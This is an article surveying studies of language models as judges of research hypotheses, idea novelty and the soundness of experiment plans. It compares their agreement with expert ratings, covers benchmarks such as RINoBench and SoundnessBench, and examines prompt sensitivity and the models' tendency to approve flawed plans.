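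The reward model could also have beaten chance just by measuring how closely a hypothesis resembled the scientist's own hypotheses, which its prompt included to represent that scientist's point of view. Scientists rated hypotheses that resembled their own as more feasible and more probable, but less novel. A model trained only on probability that relied purely on resemblance would therefore predict novelty worse than chance. The versions trained only on probability predicted novelty better than chance in all four fields, with accuracies from 52% to 62%, which suggests that they learned more than resemblance.

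The survey shows that a small model trained on experts' preferences produces much better scores than an untrained judge does. The improvement over direct comparison is smaller. When asked which hypothesis was better, Deep Research got 59%, 61% and 61% for feasibility, probability and novelty, while the general reward model got 57–66%, 64–68% and 62–63%, depending on the field. Showing that the model agrees with scientists better than their colleagues do would require a second scientist to rate the same hypotheses.

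The 61% agreement can be compared with the correlation of 0.35. If ratings follow a bell curve without ties, two raters whose scores correlate at r rank a fraction 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π of pairs the same way, so 61% agreement corresponds to a correlation of about 0.34. The best of the untrained judges therefore agreed with scientists roughly as well as one conference reviewer agrees with another. The two settings are too different for this comparison to show that the models were as good as people, but a correlation of 0.35 alone is poor evidence that they were worse.

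### Newer judges

By late 2026, researchers could test much stronger models. Liu and colleagues compared GPT-6 Astra's ratings with experts' ratings of 72 AI research ideas, one from each of six idea-writing systems in each of 12 research areas. Astra had written all the ideas, and the experts did not know which system had produced which. Averaged over six qualities, Astra's correlation with the experts was 0.59, compared with 0.57 between experts. Soundness was the only quality on which Astra agreed with the experts less well than they agreed with each other.

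The paper does not specify whether 0.59 is a correlation with individual experts, which would put Astra level with them, or with their average, which would put it below them. In either case, the sample is too small to be sure how Astra compares with an expert. For a single quality, a correlation of 0.59 on 72 ideas has a 95% interval from about 0.41 to 0.72, which includes both the correlation that would match an expert and values well below it.

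Two features of the sample could also have affected the correlation, in opposite directions. The team removed system names but did not rewrite the ideas in a common format. If Astra and the experts both rated one system's proposals higher because of their layout, their agreement would rise for a reason unrelated to the quality of the ideas. The four rival systems in the sample were also those the model judges had scored highest. Leaving out the weaker systems probably made the ideas more alike in quality, and it is harder to agree about ideas of similar quality.

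A smaller test gave a less favourable result. In *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs*, Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) studied how the papers a model reads affect the ideas it writes. They generated 45,000 ideas, had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rate a sample for validity, feasibility, significance and clarity, and averaged those ratings into a quality score. To check Sol's scores, three PhD students from the team's research group scored 20 ideas about language processing. Sol's scores had a rank correlation of 0.307 with the students' average, while the students' scores correlated with each other at 0.501.

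A fairer comparison is with a fourth student, whose ratings would be expected to correlate at 0.61 with the average of the other three. Sol's correlation was about half that. With only 20 ideas, though, the 95% interval for Sol's correlation runs from roughly −0.16 to 0.66, so Sol could be anywhere from useless to as good as another student.

The same 20 ideas gave the opposite result for novelty. A cheaper model, GPT-5.6 Luna, correlated with the students' average at 0.680 when it compared an idea with the papers that had inspired it, and at 0.504 when it compared the idea with the wider literature. The students agreed with each other less, at 0.420 and 0.143 respectively. With only 20 ideas, 0.143 is barely distinguishable from no agreement, so a model can easily exceed it.

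Wang and colleagues also had GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 rate the same 900 ideas, and measured the models' agreement with two versions of the intraclass correlation. The models agreed moderately about which ideas were better. The version that ignores constant differences in generosity was 0.55 for overall quality and 0.48 for significance. They hardly agreed on the scores themselves, and the version that counts those differences was only 0.20 for overall quality and 0.10 for significance.

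The newest models also score the same ideas differently. When Liu and colleagues' best system used GPT-6 Astra to write ideas, Astra gave them an average of 4.18 out of 5 for importance, while Claude Opus 5.5 gave them 3.26. With a pass mark of 4, the average idea would pass with Astra but fail with Opus. Anyone who uses a pass mark therefore has to set it separately for each model, using ideas that experts have already judged.

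### Why the results differ

Newer models are probably better judges. The best evidence comes from comparing models within a single study, where the ideas and the experts stay the same. On the 72 ideas, correlations with the experts rose from 0.43 for Qwen3.8-27B, the weakest of the five judges, to 0.59 for GPT-6 Astra. Comparisons between studies are much less informative because much else changes along with the model.

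Agreement may also depend on the field. The tests by Si and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues all used ideas about AI. Most AI papers appear on a preprint server whose full text is a standard part of models' training data. Bao and colleagues avoided that server and used papers in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science that are mostly absent from training data. This made the models less likely to have memorised the papers' hypotheses, but they probably also knew less about the surrounding work. Results from AI research may therefore overstate how well models would judge ideas for a medical funder.

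The spread of quality matters just as much. If a rater's correlation with experts is r, and a new set of ideas has expert scores that vary only u times as much, the correlation becomes

ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

provided the rater's errors stay the same size. With r = 0.59 and half the spread, the result is 0.34. The same judge, making the same errors, would look as good as an expert on one set of ideas and as weak as the 2025 judges on another. Qiao and colleagues' InnoEval showed a similar pattern when it became less accurate on pairs of ideas that were close in quality.

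An applicant pool usually contains some very weak proposals, and a model that can spot them will produce scores that correlate fairly well with experts' scores. The funder's difficult decisions are about the remaining proposals, which are closer in quality and which the model judges less reliably. To learn how much the model will help, a funder should measure agreement on those proposals alone.

The survey also compared models with one scientist's rating of each hypothesis, which lowered every correlation relative to studies that averaged several experts. Part of the error specific to one expert is inconsistency over time, since a scientist who rates the same hypothesis again months later will not always give the same score. If the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.7, no rater could correlate with either set above √0.7, or about 0.84, unless it could also predict how the scientist's scores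 would change.

Averaging the ratings of several human reviewers reduces the effect of each one's individual errors. When experts' ratings correlate at 0.57 with each other, as in the InsightPro study, the average of ten correlates at 0.96 with their shared judgement, compared with 0.75 for one. InnoEval tries to get a similar benefit by having a model simulate reviewers from several academic backgrounds and combining their verdicts. This should help much more if the simulated reviewers make different mistakes than if they make the same ones.

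Bao and colleagues use a formula for scientific studies that share errors, and it also applies to panels of reviewers. If the errors of n reviewers correlate at ρ, the panel is equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent reviewers. Five simulated reviewers whose errors correlate at 0.5 are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, and adding more cannot raise that number above 2. Simulating scientists had a modest effect in the survey, which suggests that changing a model's persona does not change its judgement very much. Mixing models from different developers may work better, but the judges in the 900-idea comparison still tended to agree on the ranking, and some of that agreement may come from shared mistakes.

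A model's agreement with experts can also decline over time. Bao and colleagues expect their reward model to need retraining as fields change, because it learned what scientists valued at the time of the survey. An idea that looked original to a biologist then may look routine once several laboratories have tried it. A model that still gives the idea the same score will then agree less with experts.

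## Can models tell whether an idea is new?

To judge whether an idea is new, a rater has to know the earlier work, find the closest match, and decide whether the difference matters. Even a rater that has found the right paper can treat a change of dataset as a discovery, or dismiss a clever combination because both parts already existed.

People find this hard too. In *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* (Shahid, Radensky and colleagues, 2025), two members of the team judged the novelty of 51 ideas, most of them written by a model, by comparing them with the most relevant papers from a search. They agreed moderately well (a kappa of 0.64), but they sometimes relied on papers outside the list and had trouble separating "novel" from "moderately novel". In a second round they used two categories and only the listed papers, but kappa rose only slightly, to 0.68. In four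 of the eight remaining disagreements, one judge had overlooked a detail in a paper.

They defined an idea as novel if it differed from every listed paper in its purpose, mechanism or evaluation method, if it combined these in a new way, or if it applied them to a new field. This standard is generous, and many ideas that meet it would not impress a reviewer at a leading conference.

### Scores and reasons

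Schopf and Färber (2026), in *Is this Idea Novel?*, built a test called RINoBench from peer reviews for ICLR 2022 and 2023. Reviewers had scored each submission for the novelty and significance of its technical and empirical contributions. From 6,410 submissions, the researchers kept the 3,535 whose scores differed by no more than one point, then averaged each submission's scores and sorted the averages into five categories, from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly novel). An open model condensed each paper into a problem, an objective and an approach, and merged the reviewers' comments into one explanation of the score. The researchers dropped any case in which the explanation went beyond the idea and the papers it cited, which left 1,381 ideas.

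Each model received an idea, a description of the five categories, and the abstracts of about 25 papers cited in the submission. Most of the searching was therefore already done, and the model mainly had to decide how much the differences mattered.

None of the seven models, which included GPT-5 and o3, recognised any of the 15 test ideas in category 1, the lowest. They put most ideas in categories 3 and 4. The main measure was macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for each category, so the 15 ideas in category 1 count as much as the 87 in category 3. A category's F1 is 2c / (p + a), where c is the number of ideas the model correctly put there, p is the total it put there, and a is the number that belong there.

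GPT-5 did best, with a macro-F1 of 17.2 out of 100. A rater that guessed at random, using each category as often as it occurs in the test set, would get about 20. (Its F1 in each category would equal that category's share of the ideas, and five shares that add up to 100 average 20.) The models' scores were off by about one point on average. A rater that always answered 3 would have been off by 0.86, a smaller average error than any of the seven models had.

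The models' reasons were much better than their scores. GPT-4.1 split the models' explanations into separate arguments and compared them with the reviewers' arguments. By this measure, the models matched 86–90% of the reviewers' points about what was already known and 75–86% of their points about what was new. They rarely made an argument that the idea or the cited papers didn't support.

These percentages are probably too high. The formula divides the number of the model's arguments that match the reviewers' explanation by the number of arguments in that explanation, and caps the result at 100%. A model can therefore make up for a missed point by repeating another in different words, and the models gave many more arguments than the reviewers did. The overall pattern is still plausible because it resembles GPT-5.4's mistake with the speech-software proposal. A model can list every overlap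 and difference correctly and still give them the wrong weight.

The low scores are partly due to the labels. The reviewers used a different scale from the models and rated significance along with novelty. The models' instructions also reserved category 1 for ideas whose every aspect already exists in earlier work, which is rarely true of a conference submission. A model that followed those instructions literally would rarely use the category and would lose points as a result.

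### Reading the verdict from inside the model

Newer models did no better. *Think-Probe-Respond* (Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa, 2026) ran RINoBench on six of them, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and got macro-F1 scores from 15.1 to 17.1. The paper attributes the low scores to a bias towards "medium novelty" and argues that a model's internal state contains a more accurate judgement than the rating it gives.

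Their method tries to read that judgement directly. The model first reasons about the idea, using descriptions of the five categories without numbers. When it finishes reasoning, the researchers take its hidden state, the list of numbers in the network's last layer at that moment. A logistic regression, which is a simple statistical classifier, turns this list h into a probability for each category c:

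exp(w_c · h + b_c) / Σ_k exp(w_k · h + b_k)

The researchers fit the weights w and b to the human labels on the 1,104 training ideas and leave the language model unchanged. They then add a description of the most likely category to the model's text, and the model continues with its justification.

On nine open models, the method beat the best alternative by an average of 22.3%. The alternatives included fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights, and several kinds of prompt. Most of the models also began to identify some ideas in the lowest category, but the three Qwen3 models still did not.

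However, the gain is from a very low starting point. The nine macro-F1 scores run from 20.0 to 25.2 and average about 22, while random guessing in the right proportions would get 20. Schopf and colleagues also applied the classifier to the hidden state at the first word of the reasoning, before the model had written any comparison with earlier work. Those scores average 20.0. The method corrects the tendency to choose the middle, but these results are weak evidence that models' hidden states encode how novel an idea is. The method also requires access to those hidden states, so outside users can't apply it to closed models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude.

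### The same ideas with a different prompt

Sternlicht and colleagues gave models an easier task, with labels that separate novelty from significance more carefully. Claude Opus 4.6 read the reviews of ICLR 2026 submissions and extracted passages that explicitly affirmed or disputed the contribution's originality. A doctoral student checked 50 of these passages and agreed with the model on 47.

A submission counted as novel if most of its reviewers praised its originality, none disputed it, and the paper was accepted with ratings in the top tenth of its research area. The researchers reversed every condition for the less novel group. The resulting 154 novel and 145 less novel ideas make up the human-only set. In the mixed set, the same 154 novel ideas are compared with 154 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote in a single attempt, given only the research area. Every idea is an abstract without results.

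Six models judged the ideas, all trained on data from before the submission deadline. The standard prompt defined novelty and told the model to act as a senior reviewer and not to credit haphazard combinations of known methods. The table gives macro-F1 for single ideas and the percentage of correct choices for pairs, with ties counted as errors.

| Judge | Single ideas, human-only | Single ideas, mixed | Pairs, human-only | Pairs, mixed |
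| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.7 | 69.1 | 74.0 | 39.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.7 | 78.4 | 79.2 | 63.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.5 | 88.9 | 82.5 | 86.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 75.2 | 75.0 | 83.8 | 63.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64.4 | 64.5 | 83.8 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.6 | 70.5 | 83.1 | 77.9 |

Most of these results are well above chance. Sonnet 4.5 scored only 39.6% on the mixed pairs, but it tied on 35% of them and got about 61% of the rest right. However, the human ideas come from opposite ends of the rating scale, so they should be unusually easy to tell apart. The novel ideas also come from papers that reviewers rated highly overall, so a judge that could detect only general quality would do well on the human-only set.

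The researchers then changed the prompt one element at a time. In one version, they told the model that conference reviewers had judged one of the two ideas novel and the other not, and asked it to pick the novel one. In another, they left out the reviewers and asked only which idea was novel. On the mixed pairs, GPT-5.4 was right 93.5% of the time when the prompt mentioned reviewers and 40.9% when it didn't. Its verdict changed on 55.8% of the pairs, even though the ideas were the same in both prompts.

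On human-only pairs, GPT-5.4 lost only about 7 points from the same change, while Opus 4.6 lost about 21. A team that tested both judges only on human ideas would have concluded that GPT-5.4 was more stable, which is badly wrong for generated ideas.

Other changes to the prompt also affected the judges differently. Removing the warning about haphazard combinations made every judge less accurate on mixed pairs. For single ideas in the mixed set, the same change raised Sonnet 4.5's score by 12.7 points and lowered Opus 4.5's by 8.2.

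Wording often had a larger effect than changes that might seem more important. Reducing the reasoning effort from high to low lowered scores by at most 7 points and sometimes raised them. Rewriting each abstract as a short plan, with a purpose and a mechanism, changed the scores for single ideas by −8.2 to +1.6 points. Giving the judge five related abstracts raised some scores by up to 16 points but left others roughly the same.

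Telling a model that reviewers approved of one idea may help because the model can then look for signs of a successful conference paper, such as a specific problem and a specific method, without comparing either idea with earlier work. Differences in prose style probably don't explain the effect. When the researchers rewrote all the ideas as plans in the same format, GPT-5.4's gap between the two prompts grew from 53 points to 68.

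### Are the generated ideas really less novel?

The accuracy figures for the mixed set assume that every generated idea is less novel than the human ideas. Experts in the study by Si and colleagues rated AI ideas as more novel than human ones, but that study compared different kinds of ideas. Researchers wrote its human ideas for the experiment, and its AI ideas were the top picks from a large pool. Sternlicht's team compared some of the most original papers at a conference with a model's first attempt.

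The researchers also asked a computer science professor to judge 30 pairs without knowing which ideas were generated. These included all 21 mixed pairs that Opus 4.6 had failed to get right with the standard prompt. The professor chose the human idea in all 30 pairs and judged none of the generated ideas novel. One person's opinion is limited evidence, and the professor may have recognised the AI ideas from their vagueness. Still, Opus 4.6 had agreed with the labels on the other 133 pairs, so there is little sign that many labels are wrong. It is less safe to assume the labels are right for stronger models that write better ideas.

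The instability doesn't depend on this assumption. Correcting any wrong labels could change GPT-5.4's accuracy with each prompt, but its verdicts would still differ between the two prompts on 55.8% of the pairs. At most one of two different verdicts can be right, so the two prompts' average accuracy can't exceed 100 − 55.8/2, or about 72%, whatever the correct labels are.

In practice, a team would use either prompt to find out whether an idea is new. The prompts could be read as different questions, because reviewers may call an idea novel when it isn't. But no reviewer had seen the generated ideas, so the prompt that mentioned reviewers referred to a review that never took place.

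Research teams often use novelty judges to compare idea-writing systems, and here too the prompt can determine whether the stronger system shows a clear advantage or none. Opus 4.6 judged 154 pairs in which one idea came from Claude Opus 4.5 and the other from the weaker Sonnet 4.5. With the standard prompt, it chose the Opus 4.5 idea in 59.7% of pairs. When asked which idea reviewers had judged more novel, it chose the Opus 4.5 idea in 47.4%.

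### Research questions from papers and from models

*On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) studies research questions, which are simpler to judge than full ideas because they don't commit to a method. Its benchmark, RQ-Bench, has 1,434 questions from 746 frequently cited computer science papers. Language models reconstructed each question by finding the earlier work that most influenced the paper, identifying the gaps the paper addressed, and writing a question that connected those gaps to the paper's contribution. Human judges checked 50 of the questions and confirmed that the papers addressed them.

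Six models read the same earlier work and each wrote five questions per case. Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro then scored the generated questions and the real one for originality, non-obviousness and how well they addressed a gap. When Gemini scored GPT-5.5's five questions and the real one together, it rated at least one of the five as less obvious than the real question in 79% of cases. If all six questions were equally good and there were no ties, this would happen 5/6 of the time, or 83%, so the result doesn't show a strong preference for generated questions.

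Two experts judged 50 pairs of questions without knowing which were real. Each pair contained a real question and the best-scoring of five that GPT-5.5 generated. One expert chose the real question as less obvious in 78% of pairs, and the other did in 56%. Gemini chose the real question in 8% of pairs and the generated one in 82%. DeepSeek chose the real question in 18% and the generated one in 52%.

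Sinhahajari and colleagues report the raw agreement between each pair of raters. The table adds the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater chose each answer, and the resulting kappa.

| Raters | Raw agreement | Expected by chance | Cohen's kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert 1 and Expert 2 | 60% | 49% | 0.21 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 52% | 47% | 0.09 |
| Expert 1 and Gemini | 22% | 19% | 0.04 |
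| Expert 1 and DeepSeek | 28% | 24% | 0.06 |
| Expert 2 and Gemini | 40% | 36% | 0.06 |
| Expert 2 and DeepSeek | 34% | 32% | 0.03 |

The experts mostly favoured real questions and the models mostly favoured generated ones, which explains most of the difference in raw agreement. After correction for chance, even the experts agreed only slightly about which pairs were exceptions. The study is therefore good evidence that these models rate generated questions too highly by experts' standards, but much weaker evidence about how well a model can tell one generated question from another.

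Selection may have exaggerated the gap. The generated question in each pair was chosen because models had scored it highly, so any luck in those scores raised its rating from the models but not from the experts. Even so, the result is more convincing than the similar preference for AI hypotheses in Bao and colleagues' survey, because here the experts judged both kinds of text.

The experts said many generated questions were narrow and stayed too close to the papers behind them. When asked to score this directly, Gemini rated the real question as less tied to its sources in 82% of pairs, and DeepSeek did so in 90%. The models could evidently detect the problem, but they didn't lower their novelty scores for it.

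The researchers then removed some restrictions from the prompt Gemini had used to write questions. The new questions were about as broad as the real ones, but Gemini's average originality score for them fell from 2.39 to 1.90 out of 3. Gemini may have been scoring narrow detail as originality. The experts still chose the real questions in 62% and 56% of pairs, so narrowness was not the only problem with Gemini's questions.

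### Searching the literature first

Many novelty checkers search for papers before they judge an idea. This clearly helps when the idea is already published. For example, a search tool lowered Co-Scientist's novelty scores for such ideas.

The Idea Novelty Checker, which Shahid and colleagues built, uses such a search. A model generates keywords and possible paper titles from the idea and searches for them, while a separate search looks for similar passages of text. The system keeps the 100 papers whose embeddings (numerical summaries of meaning) are closest to the idea's. A model then ranks these papers by how well they match the idea's purpose, mechanism, evaluation and field, and keeps the top ten. Finally, a model compares the idea with those ten papers and decides whether it is novel, guided by 15 examples that the researchers had labelled.

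The ranking step made a large difference in a test on 58 ideas that were not novel. The full system correctly rejected 90% of them. When the model ranked papers by general relevance instead, the system rejected only 14%, even though on average about eight of the ten papers were the same. With a plain keyword search, it rejected 5%. One or two missing papers can apparently decide the verdict. The test contained no novel ideas, so it doesn't measure how often the full system would wrongly reject one.

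On the researchers' main test set of 32 ideas, which had supplied 13 of those 58, the checker's verdicts agreed with the human labels with a kappa of 0.59. When given the same ten papers as the checker, Si and colleagues' novelty prompt got 0.52 and AI Scientist's got 0.05. The checker's accuracy was 81% and that of Si and colleagues' prompt was 78%, a difference of only one idea. The checker also had an advantage because the researchers who labelled the test ideas had labelled the examples in its prompt.

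Shen, Druckmann and Zou (2026), in *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning*, provide more independent evidence that retrieval-based checkers can work. Their scorer finds up to 45 papers, keeps the ten closest by embedding, and has Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate the idea from 1 to 10. They tested it on 98 ideas from Si and colleagues' study, half of them written by people. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.41 with the experts' average novelty scores, which is respectable given how often the experts disagreed.

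Shen and colleagues also report that the scorer differed from individual experts by 1.70 points on average, while the experts differed from each other by 1.73. This is limited evidence that the scorer can judge ideas, because if two experts' scores vary independently, a rater that always gives the average score will usually be closer to each expert than they are to each other. The correlation is better evidence, because a rater that gave every idea the same score would show no correlation.

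In the study by Sternlicht and colleagues, specialised checkers did worse than a simple prompt. With Opus 4.6 as the model, the Idea Novelty Checker scored a macro-F1 of 56 on the human-only set, and AI Scientist's checker scored 65. A single call to the same model with the standard prompt and no search scored 78. It cost about $5 for the whole set, compared with $30 and $78 for the specialised checkers.

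Part of this gap may come from different definitions of novelty. The Idea Novelty Checker accepts an idea as novel if it differs from earlier work in one important respect, while the labels reflect what impressed reviewers at a competitive conference. With Opus 4.6, the checker had an F1 of 71 on novel ideas but only 41 on less novel ones, as one would expect if its standard were too generous. Someone who wants to avoid duplicating published work might reasonably prefer the checker's standard.

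Retrieval can also cause new mistakes. The researchers examined ten cases in which GPT-5.4 was consistently right without retrieval and consistently wrong with it. One idea combined two existing ways of measuring the distance between probability distributions. Without retrieval, GPT-5.4 identified both methods as known but judged the combination new, as the reviewers had. When given a separate paper on each method, the model dismissed the idea as a direct combination of the two.

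GPT-5.4 made the opposite mistake with a generated idea for a system that would learn about taste and smell from images, language, sound and molecular structure. It first classed the idea as a broad mix of known components, then changed its verdict to novel after reading five related papers and finding that none covered the whole idea. The prompt specified novelty "in relation to the provided related work", which may have led the model to disregard its prior knowledge.

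A more thorough search did not solve the problem. The researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model than any of the six judges, unlimited web searches. It had a macro-F1 of 78 on the mixed set, 11 points below Opus 4.6 when given five abstracts, and cost ten times as much. The two systems used different models, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the extra searching.

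## Can models recognise an unsound research plan?

A research plan can look thorough yet be unable to test its new idea. One plan in SoundnessBench proposed a small language model, FreeLM, that would handle many tasks without fine-tuning on each. The team planned to compare it with GPT-3 and InstructGPT, much larger models that would see few or no examples of each task. But FreeLM's training data included examples from the tasks in the test, so it could score higher simply because it had trained on them. The conference's reviewers raised this objection. GPT-5.4 noted that the plan didn't clearly discuss how to keep test material out of the training data, but approved it. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also approved it.

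Other plans fail because the test is too easy or measures the wrong thing. One team wanted to show that a new mathematical function would improve neural networks, especially for generating images, but planned to test it only on MNIST, a set of small pictures of handwritten digits. Almost any network does well on MNIST. The speech-software plan promised efficiency but included no measurement of it.

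### Most unsound plans get approved

To build SoundnessBench, Ho and colleagues started with 35,209 ICLR submissions from 2022 to 2026. They kept papers whose reviewers were fairly confident and gave similar soundness scores. They labelled a paper's plan "high" (called sound here) if its average score was at least 3 out of 4 and "low" (unsound) if it was 2 or less, and dropped the rest. Gemini 2.5 Pro then extracted each paper's hypothesis and planned experiments, staying close to the original wording. Two other models split each extract into separate claims and checked them against the paper. The researchers kept a plan only if the paper supported at least 70% of its claims. This left 641 sound plans and 458 unsound plans.

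Twelve models judged every plan with two prompts. The standard prompt described the two labels neutrally. The strict prompt told the model to answer "low" unless the plan gave clear evidence of rigour. The table shows the percentage of plans each model approved, for some of the twelve models.

| Model | Standard prompt: sound | Standard prompt: unsound | Strict prompt: sound | Strict prompt: unsound |
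| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 99.4 | 98.0 | 76.1 | 60.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.1 | 74.0 | 35.9 | 10.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2 | 71.8 | 66.4 | 27.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.8 | 62.8 | 18.8 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.6 | 35.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Mean of all 12 | 91.8 | 74.0 | 36.2 | 19.9 |

With the standard prompt, nine of the twelve models approved more than 70% of the unsound plans. This approval bias is the yes-or-no counterpart of scale compression. The strict prompt cut the mean false-positive rate from 74.0% to 19.9%, but the models then approved only 36.2% of the sound plans. GPT-5.4, which was the most critical model with the standard prompt, rejected every plan with the strict one.

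Most of the extra rejections under the strict prompt were probably mistakes. To check whether the models had found real flaws that the reviewers missed, the researchers looked only at sound plans from papers that the conference had selected for talks or highlights. The models still rejected 61.3% of these, compared with 63.8% of all the sound plans.

### Moving the threshold

Suppose a funder receives 100 plans, of which 20 are sound. At the mean rates, a model with the standard prompt approves about 78 plans, 18 of them sound. With the strict prompt it approves about 23, 7 of them sound. The share of approved plans that are sound rises only from 24% to 31%, and the funder loses 11 of the 18 sound plans it would have kept with the standard prompt.

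Switching from the strict prompt to the standard one gains about 11 sound plans but lets through about 43 more unsound ones. That is worthwhile only if a sound plan is worth at least roughly four times what it costs to run an unsound one. A stricter prompt doesn't make the model better at telling sound plans from unsound ones, which is what the funder needs.

Signal detection theory separates the two things. It treats a judge as someone who forms an impression of how good each plan is and approves those above a threshold. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, apply the standard formulas to language models:

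d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

Here H is the share of sound plans approved, F is the share of unsound plans approved, and z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the judge tells sound plans from unsound ones, and is 0 if it can't tell them apart at all. The criterion, c, is the judge's threshold for approving a plan, which is negative for a lenient judge and positive for a strict one.

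The strict prompt made Claude Opus 4.6 much stricter (c rose from −1.24 to 0.08) but no better at telling sound plans from unsound ones (d′ fell from 1.33 to 1.01). GPT-5.4 with the standard prompt had a d′ of 1.04 and a c of −0.14, almost the same as Opus with the strict prompt. With the standard prompt, GPT-5.4 approves half as many unsound plans as Opus, mostly because its threshold for approval is stricter, so the lower approval rate alone doesn't show that it is a better critic.

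The table below adds two comparisons to the 100-plan example. The first is a rule Ho and colleagues tested that used only a plan's length, with the cutoff halfway between the average lengths of sound and unsound plans. The second, in the bottom row, is a hypothetical judge with a d′ of 2 and a neutral threshold.

| Judge | Sound plans approved (of 20) | Unsound plans approved (of 80) | Share of approved plans that are sound |
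| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average model, standard prompt | 18 | 59 | 24% |
| Average model, strict prompt | 7 | 16 | 31% |
| Length rule | 13 | 33 | 28% |
| Hypothetical judge with d′ = 2 | 17 | 13 | 57% |

The length rule had a slight advantage because the researchers set its cutoff using the labels. Even so, the average model did surprisingly little better than a rule that doesn't depend on what the plan proposes.

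Dong and colleagues also showed that a language model's threshold can move independently of its sensitivity. They asked models questions such as whether to use a humidifier in a very dry room. They made four models more likely to say yes, with no significant change in sensitivity, by altering each model's internal activity and then training the model to imitate its altered copy. Most of the 44 models they studied leaned towards "no" on these questions, so approval bias is unlikely to be just a general tendency to say yes.

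In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) found a similar bias when 14 models checked model-written feedback on students' faulty programs. Most of the models accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Even when four votes were enough to reject a piece of feedback, the group rejected only 30.9% of the invalid feedback.

### Did the reviewers know too much?

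One objection to SoundnessBench is that reviewers may have given some papers low scores because the results were disappointing, and a model given only the plan has no access to those results.

Ho and colleagues reply by pointing to the 327 plans that researchers judged without seeing the results. On these plans, the models' mean false-positive rate with the standard prompt was 64.8% against those researchers' labels and 65.3% against the reviewers' labels. The bias therefore doesn't depend on the reviewers having seen the results.

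The published percentages imply that the experts called 86 of the 327 plans sound, compared with 119 by the reviewers' scores, and that the two sets of labels agreed on 260 plans (a kappa of about 0.53). The experts were stricter than the reviewers, whereas they should have been more lenient if hiding the results made bad plans look good. The average model approved about 72% of these plans, compared with 26% for the experts.

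The experts also distinguished sound plans from unsound ones better than the models did. If the reviewers' labels are correct, the experts approved 58% of the sound plans and 8% of the unsound ones, while the average model with the strict prompt approved 27% of the sound plans and 16% of the unsound ones.

Only one expert judged each plan, which limits this comparison. Gemini may also have left out an important control when it extracted some of the 50 plans that reviewers scored as sound but experts called unsound. The models read the same extracts, though, so missing details should have made them more critical too.

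### Why models approve flawed plans

The experiments in a plan do affect the models' judgments. SoundnessBench replaced the datasets and metrics in 100 sound plans with ones from an unrelated field, and GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. These mismatches were obvious, though, and real plans usually have subtler flaws.

Searching the literature didn't help much. ScholarEval looks up earlier work on each method in a plan and scores the method from 0 to 10. Nearly every plan averaged above 7. With a pass mark of 8, ScholarEval approved 73% of the sound plans and 66% of the unsound ones. Ho and colleagues call this a modest improvement because its macro-F1 was higher than that of either prompt on the same plans. But a 7-point gap on 350 plans could easily be due to chance, so the higher macro-F1 probably reflects a more balanced threshold.

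A version of Qwen3.5-35B without the training that makes chatbots agreeable approved 81.0% of the unsound plans, and the chat version approved 80.8%. That training therefore does not seem to be the cause of the high approval rate.

The models' written reasons suggest that they identify flaws but give them too little weight. GPT-5.4 rated FreeLM's plan closer to "high" than "low" because it had several baselines, standard metrics and useful ablations. One fatal flaw can make an experiment worthless however good the rest is, so a plan shouldn't be graded by weighing strengths against flaws, as an essay reasonably can be. The prompt may have encouraged this mistake by offering only two labels.

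### Finding a planted flaw

Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Tampered ML*, avoided the problem of uncertain labels by planting the flaws. They had Claude Opus 4.6 reconstruct experiments from highly rated machine-learning papers and make a copy of each with one flaw added, such as more tuning for one method than for its rival. The typical plan was about 1,050 words long, and the typical edit changed 2% of the text. After they removed pairs that were easy for some models, 1,858 pairs remained. Each model saw every pair in both orders and got credit only if it picked the sounder plan both times, so random guessing would score 25%.

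Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 scored 78–79%, while Opus 4.6 scored 43%. Removing easy pairs may have lowered the scores of some older models more than others, but the gap is large enough to suggest that newer models are much better at this. SoundnessBench tested nothing newer than GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so its error rates may be too high for current models.

However, a funder usually has no clean copy to compare with a flawed plan. When the models scored each plan separately from 0 to 100, the best model, Opus 5, scored the original above its flawed copy only 68.8% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A model that scores every plan too high can still do well on this test, because only the order of the two scores counts. The low result therefore shows that the models have limited ability to tell sound plans from flawed ones, in addition to any problem with the threshold.

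Ebadian and colleagues found the same failure to weigh flaws properly. One model identified that a flawed plan leaked information the system wasn't supposed to have, but chose it because it disclosed the leak. Others treated common practice as proof that a method was valid. Telling the models that one plan contained a flaw improved their accuracy, and naming the type of flaw improved it further. Asking about leakage, unfair comparisons and unsuitable metrics one by one might therefore work better than asking whether the plan is sound. But the improvement came from prompts that truthfully said there was a flaw, and the same questions might produce false alarms on good plans.

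People with graduate training in machine learning checked 210 pairs, and the team estimates from their verdicts that 86% of the benchmark's flaws are real and serious. Before learning which plan was flawed, these people preferred the original in only 59% of pairs. This suggests that people also find such flaws hard to spot, although the sample contained extra hard cases and the researchers didn't intend this step as a test of human skill.

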